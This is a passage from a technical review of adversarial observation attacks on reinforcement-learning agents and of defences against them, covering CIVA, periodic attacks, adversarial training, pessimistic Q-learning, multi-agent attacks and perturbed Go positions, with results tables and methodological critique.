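If an attacker adds 1 to a single observation, the state moves by 0.1 and then drifts back. If the attacker adds 1 at every step, the shift grows towards $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$. If the attacker alternates between adding and subtracting 1, the shifts mostly cancel, and the state settles into swinging $0.1/(1+0.9)$, or about 0.05, to either side of its unperturbed value. The last two attacks change every observation by the same amount, but the constant one moves the state 19 times as far. A real network learns what to remember, so the effect will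 vary, but perturbations computed separately for each frame may also partly cancel.

The attack in *CIVA* tries to avoid this by reusing a few directions. It has two stages:

1. Before the attack, projected gradient descent computes perturbations for 600 frames of play, each of which lowers the critic's estimate of future reward. Each perturbation is a list of 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels in three colours). A singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a set of lists, reduces them to 32 directions.
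2. During the attack, the search adjusts only the 32 weights on these directions. The attacker then mixes 75 percent of the previous weights with 25 percent of the new ones, so the perturbation changes slowly.

CIVA lowers the critic's estimate without targeting a specific action, so it is not a targeted attack. DreamerV3's actor selects the action, so the attack works only if the altered internal state also misleads the actor.

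The tests used an L-infinity budget of 24/255 and began the attack at step 200 of a 1,000-step episode, which implies an attack frequency of 80 percent. The table covers Pong and Crafter, a survival game that rewards achievements such as collecting materials. "Drop" is the share of its normal reward that the agent loses, SSIM measures how similar the attacked picture is to the true one, and "change" is how much the perturbation differs from one frame to the next, in grey levels per value. MAD pushes the agent's action probabilities as far as possible from normal, and UAP-RL adds the same fixed pattern to every frame.

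| Attack | Pong drop | SSIM | Change | Crafter drop | SSIM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 67% | 0.864 | 4.4 | 20% | 0.874 | 6.3 |
| UAP-RL | 14% | 0.344 | 0 | 30% | 0.527 | 0 |
| PA-AD | 19% | 0.697 | 4.0 | 20% | 0.478 | 8.1 |
| Illusory | 24% | 0.599 | 9.6 | 20% | 0.495 | 20.0 |
| DAPGD | 10% | 0.719 | 17.2 | 10% | 0.529 | 33.6 |
| CIVA | 86% | 0.566 | 0.4 | 30% | 0.970 | 0.3 |

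CIVA did the most damage on Pong and tied with the fixed pattern on Crafter. Its perturbations were steadier than those of every rival except the fixed pattern. CIVA had the highest SSIM on Crafter but the second lowest on Pong, so whether its perturbations look natural depends on the game.

The 86 percent drop on Pong also overstates the attack's effect. The agent's margin fell from 21 to 3, so it still outscored its opponent, and the reward change is 0.43 on the 42-point scale used earlier. Zhang and colleagues' attack reduced a plain DQN's score to −21 with a budget 24 times smaller, although it attacked from the first step. However, Guo and colleagues' automated search removed about all of DreamerV3's normalised reward on average over 26 Atari games, so CIVA's result probably understates what a stronger attacker could do.

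Some details weaken the comparison between attacks. The results are supposed to be averages over five episodes, but all six attacked Pong scores are whole numbers, which is unlikely for averages, so they may come from single games. The appendix of *CIVA* also describes PA-AD as a policy that outputs the whole perturbation, which matches SA-RL rather than the original PA-AD.

In tests on a simulated walking robot, the full attack cut the robot's reward by 26 percent. The reduction was 7 percent with 32 random directions in place of the learned ones, and 13 percent with an unrestricted search of all pixels and no smoothing. Removing only the smoothing raised the reduction slightly, to 27 percent. The damage therefore comes from the choice of directions, and the smoothing mainly makes the perturbation flicker less.

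### Periodic attacks on agents with memory

The ARB4WM benchmark by Zhang, Tan and colleagues includes the missing measurements for attacks at regular intervals, but on four simulated control tasks rather than games. The table shows the results for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents tested. Each value is the agent's average return over budgets from 0 to 0.12, as a share of the maximum of 1,000. The attack column averages five kinds of attack.

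| Frames perturbed | Frequency | Under attack | Under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| First half | 50% | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Second half | 50% | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Every second | 50% | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Every fourth | 25% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth | 17% | 0.95 | 0.96 |

When the attacks hit only 25 percent of steps, they did little more harm than random noise. Lin and colleagues had found that attacking 25 percent of steps was enough to match an every-step attack on Atari agents. Memory could explain the difference, because three clean frames in a row give the agent time to correct its internal state. Timing could also explain it, because Lin and colleagues' method selected which steps to attack, while these attacks followed a fixed schedule. Testing well-timed attacks on the same agents would distinguish between the two explanations.

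The three attacks at 50 percent also do different amounts of damage, and the damage is greatest when they come early. They would be equally stealthy if measured by attack frequency alone, and frequency doesn't predict which will do the most damage.

### Agents trained under attack

In adversarial training, an agent keeps learning while an attacker perturbs its observations. Li, Pan and Cambria fine-tuned their DQN agents against their own learned attacker, with projected gradient descent (PGD) as the perturbation method, and then attacked the agents again with all three perturbation methods. The table gives average scores.

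| Game | Original, no attack | Retrained, no attack | One step | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.9 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 19.9 | 19.2 |
| Boxing | 70 | 75 | 41 | 59 | 36 |
| Fishing Derby | 30.6 | 31.3 | 27.2 | 30.1 | 10.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 805 | 1,020 | 587 | 660 | 464 |
| Seaquest | 1,178 | 1,400 | 980 | 1,080 | 950 |

Retraining seems to have greatly improved the agent's resistance on Pong. The attack's index of 0.98 against the original agent implies a score of about −19 or lower, while the retrained agent scored 19.9 under the same kind of attack. Retraining gave less protection against other perturbations. Carlini–Wagner had been the least effective method against the original agents, but it did the most damage to the retrained ones in four of the five games.

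These results include only rewards, so the new agent may look robust only because its play led the attacker to strike less often. The attacker learned its timing on the original agent, and Li, Pan and Cambria don't describe retraining it for the new one. Data on how often the attacker struck the new agent would settle this. A comparison agent with the same amount of extra training but no attacks would also help, since normal scores rose in all five games.

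Training against the strongest possible attacker can be costly. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared ordinary PPO training with training that maximises reward under the worst perturbation. They argue that the worst-case attacker creates many poor strategies that training can't easily improve on. Their own method, BAR-PPO, trains against an attacker that changes the agent's action probabilities as much as possible, and mixes in ordinary training. These are the results for the simulated Ant robot, with the worst return from six attacks:

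| Training | No attack | Worst attack | Share of return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,381 | −3,107 | 158% |
| Worst-case | 1,709 | 1,648 | 4% |
| BAR-PPO | 5,024 | 2,825 | 44% |

The robot trained against worst-case attacks lost clearly the smallest share of its return, but the BAR-PPO robot still earned far more under its worst attack than the worst-case robot earned without any attack. An agent with little skill has little return to lose, so relative loss should always be reported with the return that remains.

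The ranking of attacks also depends on how the victim was trained. When an Ant robot was trained with a defence from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, PA-AD reduced its return to 2,355 and SA-RL reduced it to 4,227. When the robot was trained with the RADIAL defence instead, the order reversed, with PA-AD reducing the return to 3,261 and SA-RL to 2,364. A ranking based on one victim may therefore mislead someone defending another.

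### Caution at the moment of choice

An agent can also defend itself through how it chooses actions. In pessimistic Q-learning, the agent tracks which true states fit everything it has seen and done, then picks the action with the best worst-case value over those states. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* separated the effect of this rule from that of the training usually used with it, and found that the rule provided most of the protection.

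On a small grid of 25 squares, where the attacker could shift the agent's apparent position by one square, the rule greatly lowered scores even without an attack. An ordinary agent averaged 7 points without an attack and −969 in the worst condition tested for each training run. The pessimistic agent averaged −687 without an attack and −744 in the worst condition. Its score fell so little under attack only because it was already very low in normal play, where about 70 percent of episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. The agent often stayed away from the goal because a bomb might have been nearby. When the same agent instead chose the highest-value action at its true position, its median score was 7.

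On the cart-pole task, both agents scored the maximum of 500 without an attack, so pessimism did not lower the score as it had on the grid. Under a search-based attack, the pessimistic agent averaged 459 and the ordinary one 300. The perturbation budget on the grid was large relative to the map, which probably explains much of the difference between the two tasks.

Simpler defences only filter the observations. Averaging the last three observations had mixed results, although Mohan and colleagues describe it as consistently strong. In the moon-landing game, it raised the share of reward that the SAC agent kept under projected gradient descent from 59 to 75 percent, but on the motorway it cut the SAC driver's share from 100 to 53 percent. A detector that replaced suspicious observations with the last clean one gave the DQN agent a large negative reward in the moon-landing game, where its reward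 with no defence was positive.

These evaluations of defended agents mainly report reward. Neither Mohan and colleagues nor Li, Lv and colleagues give an attack frequency or a success rate in their main results. The study of pessimistic Q-learning adds one figure close to a success rate. On a continuous version of the grid, projected gradient descent could change the ordinary agent's preferred action at 28 percent of the states it visited, but the average score fell only from 4.08 to 4.06. An attacker that searched for the most harmful action within the same budget lowered the score to −20.75. Both measures are needed to show that the first attack could change many of the agent's choices while doing little harm.

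### Attacking one player in a team

In a game with several cooperating agents, the attacker must also choose which one to mislead. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdapAM, which picks one agent and one target action at each step. The attacker can't see inside the victims' networks, so it trains substitutes to imitate their behaviour and uses the Carlini–Wagner method on the substitutes.

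In a StarCraft battle with a team of eight, attacking one agent at every step cut the win rate from 100 percent to zero. Training the team against varied attackers barely helped, as its win rate still fell from 94 percent to zero. In a larger battle with a team of 27, the ordinary team's win rate fell from 94 to 28 percent under attack, and the robust team's fell from 84 to 29 percent.

A rival method, which added random perturbations to every agent's observations, lowered the ordinary team's win rate slightly further in the largest battle, to 23 percent. But its perturbations there were about twice as large (0.39 against 0.19), and a detector that looked for unusual actions caught it much more reliably.

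Attack frequency should be measured here by the share of observations altered as well as the share of steps attacked. In these results, AdapAM attacks at every step, but with 27 agents it alters only one observation in 27, or 3.7 percent. The rival method also attacks at every step but alters every observation. Chen and colleagues also tested lower frequencies, down to 15 percent of steps, but they chose those frequencies as settings and did not measure them as results.

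They don't report how often the chosen agent took the target action. They cite a 100 percent success rate for the Carlini–Wagner method, but that rate applies to the network on which the attacker computes the perturbation. Here that network is a substitute, and the victim may respond differently to the same perturbation.

### Extra stones on a Go board

Go programs modelled on AlphaZero combine a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and the search might be expected to catch a blunder. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) tested such programs by adding one or two meaningless stones to a position, which left the right way to play essentially unchanged. The attack counted as successful if the program chose a move so bad that even a beginner could recognize the mistake.

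By adding two stones, the attack could make KataGo, a widely used Go program, play a losing move in 58 percent of a set of AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. KataGo ran only 50 search simulations per move, so a deeper search might avoid some of these errors. Amateur players checked the examples and agreed that 90 percent of them led to an obviously inferior move.

The number of stones replaces the perturbation budget, and human judgement replaces the norm as the test of whether a change matters. The 58 percent is a rate per game, so it can't be compared with a success rate per attempt. If an attacker could try 200 independent positions in each game, a success rate of only 0.43 percent per position would produce at least one blunder in 58 percent of games. One such blunder can decide a game of Go, so even a low rate per position could matter.
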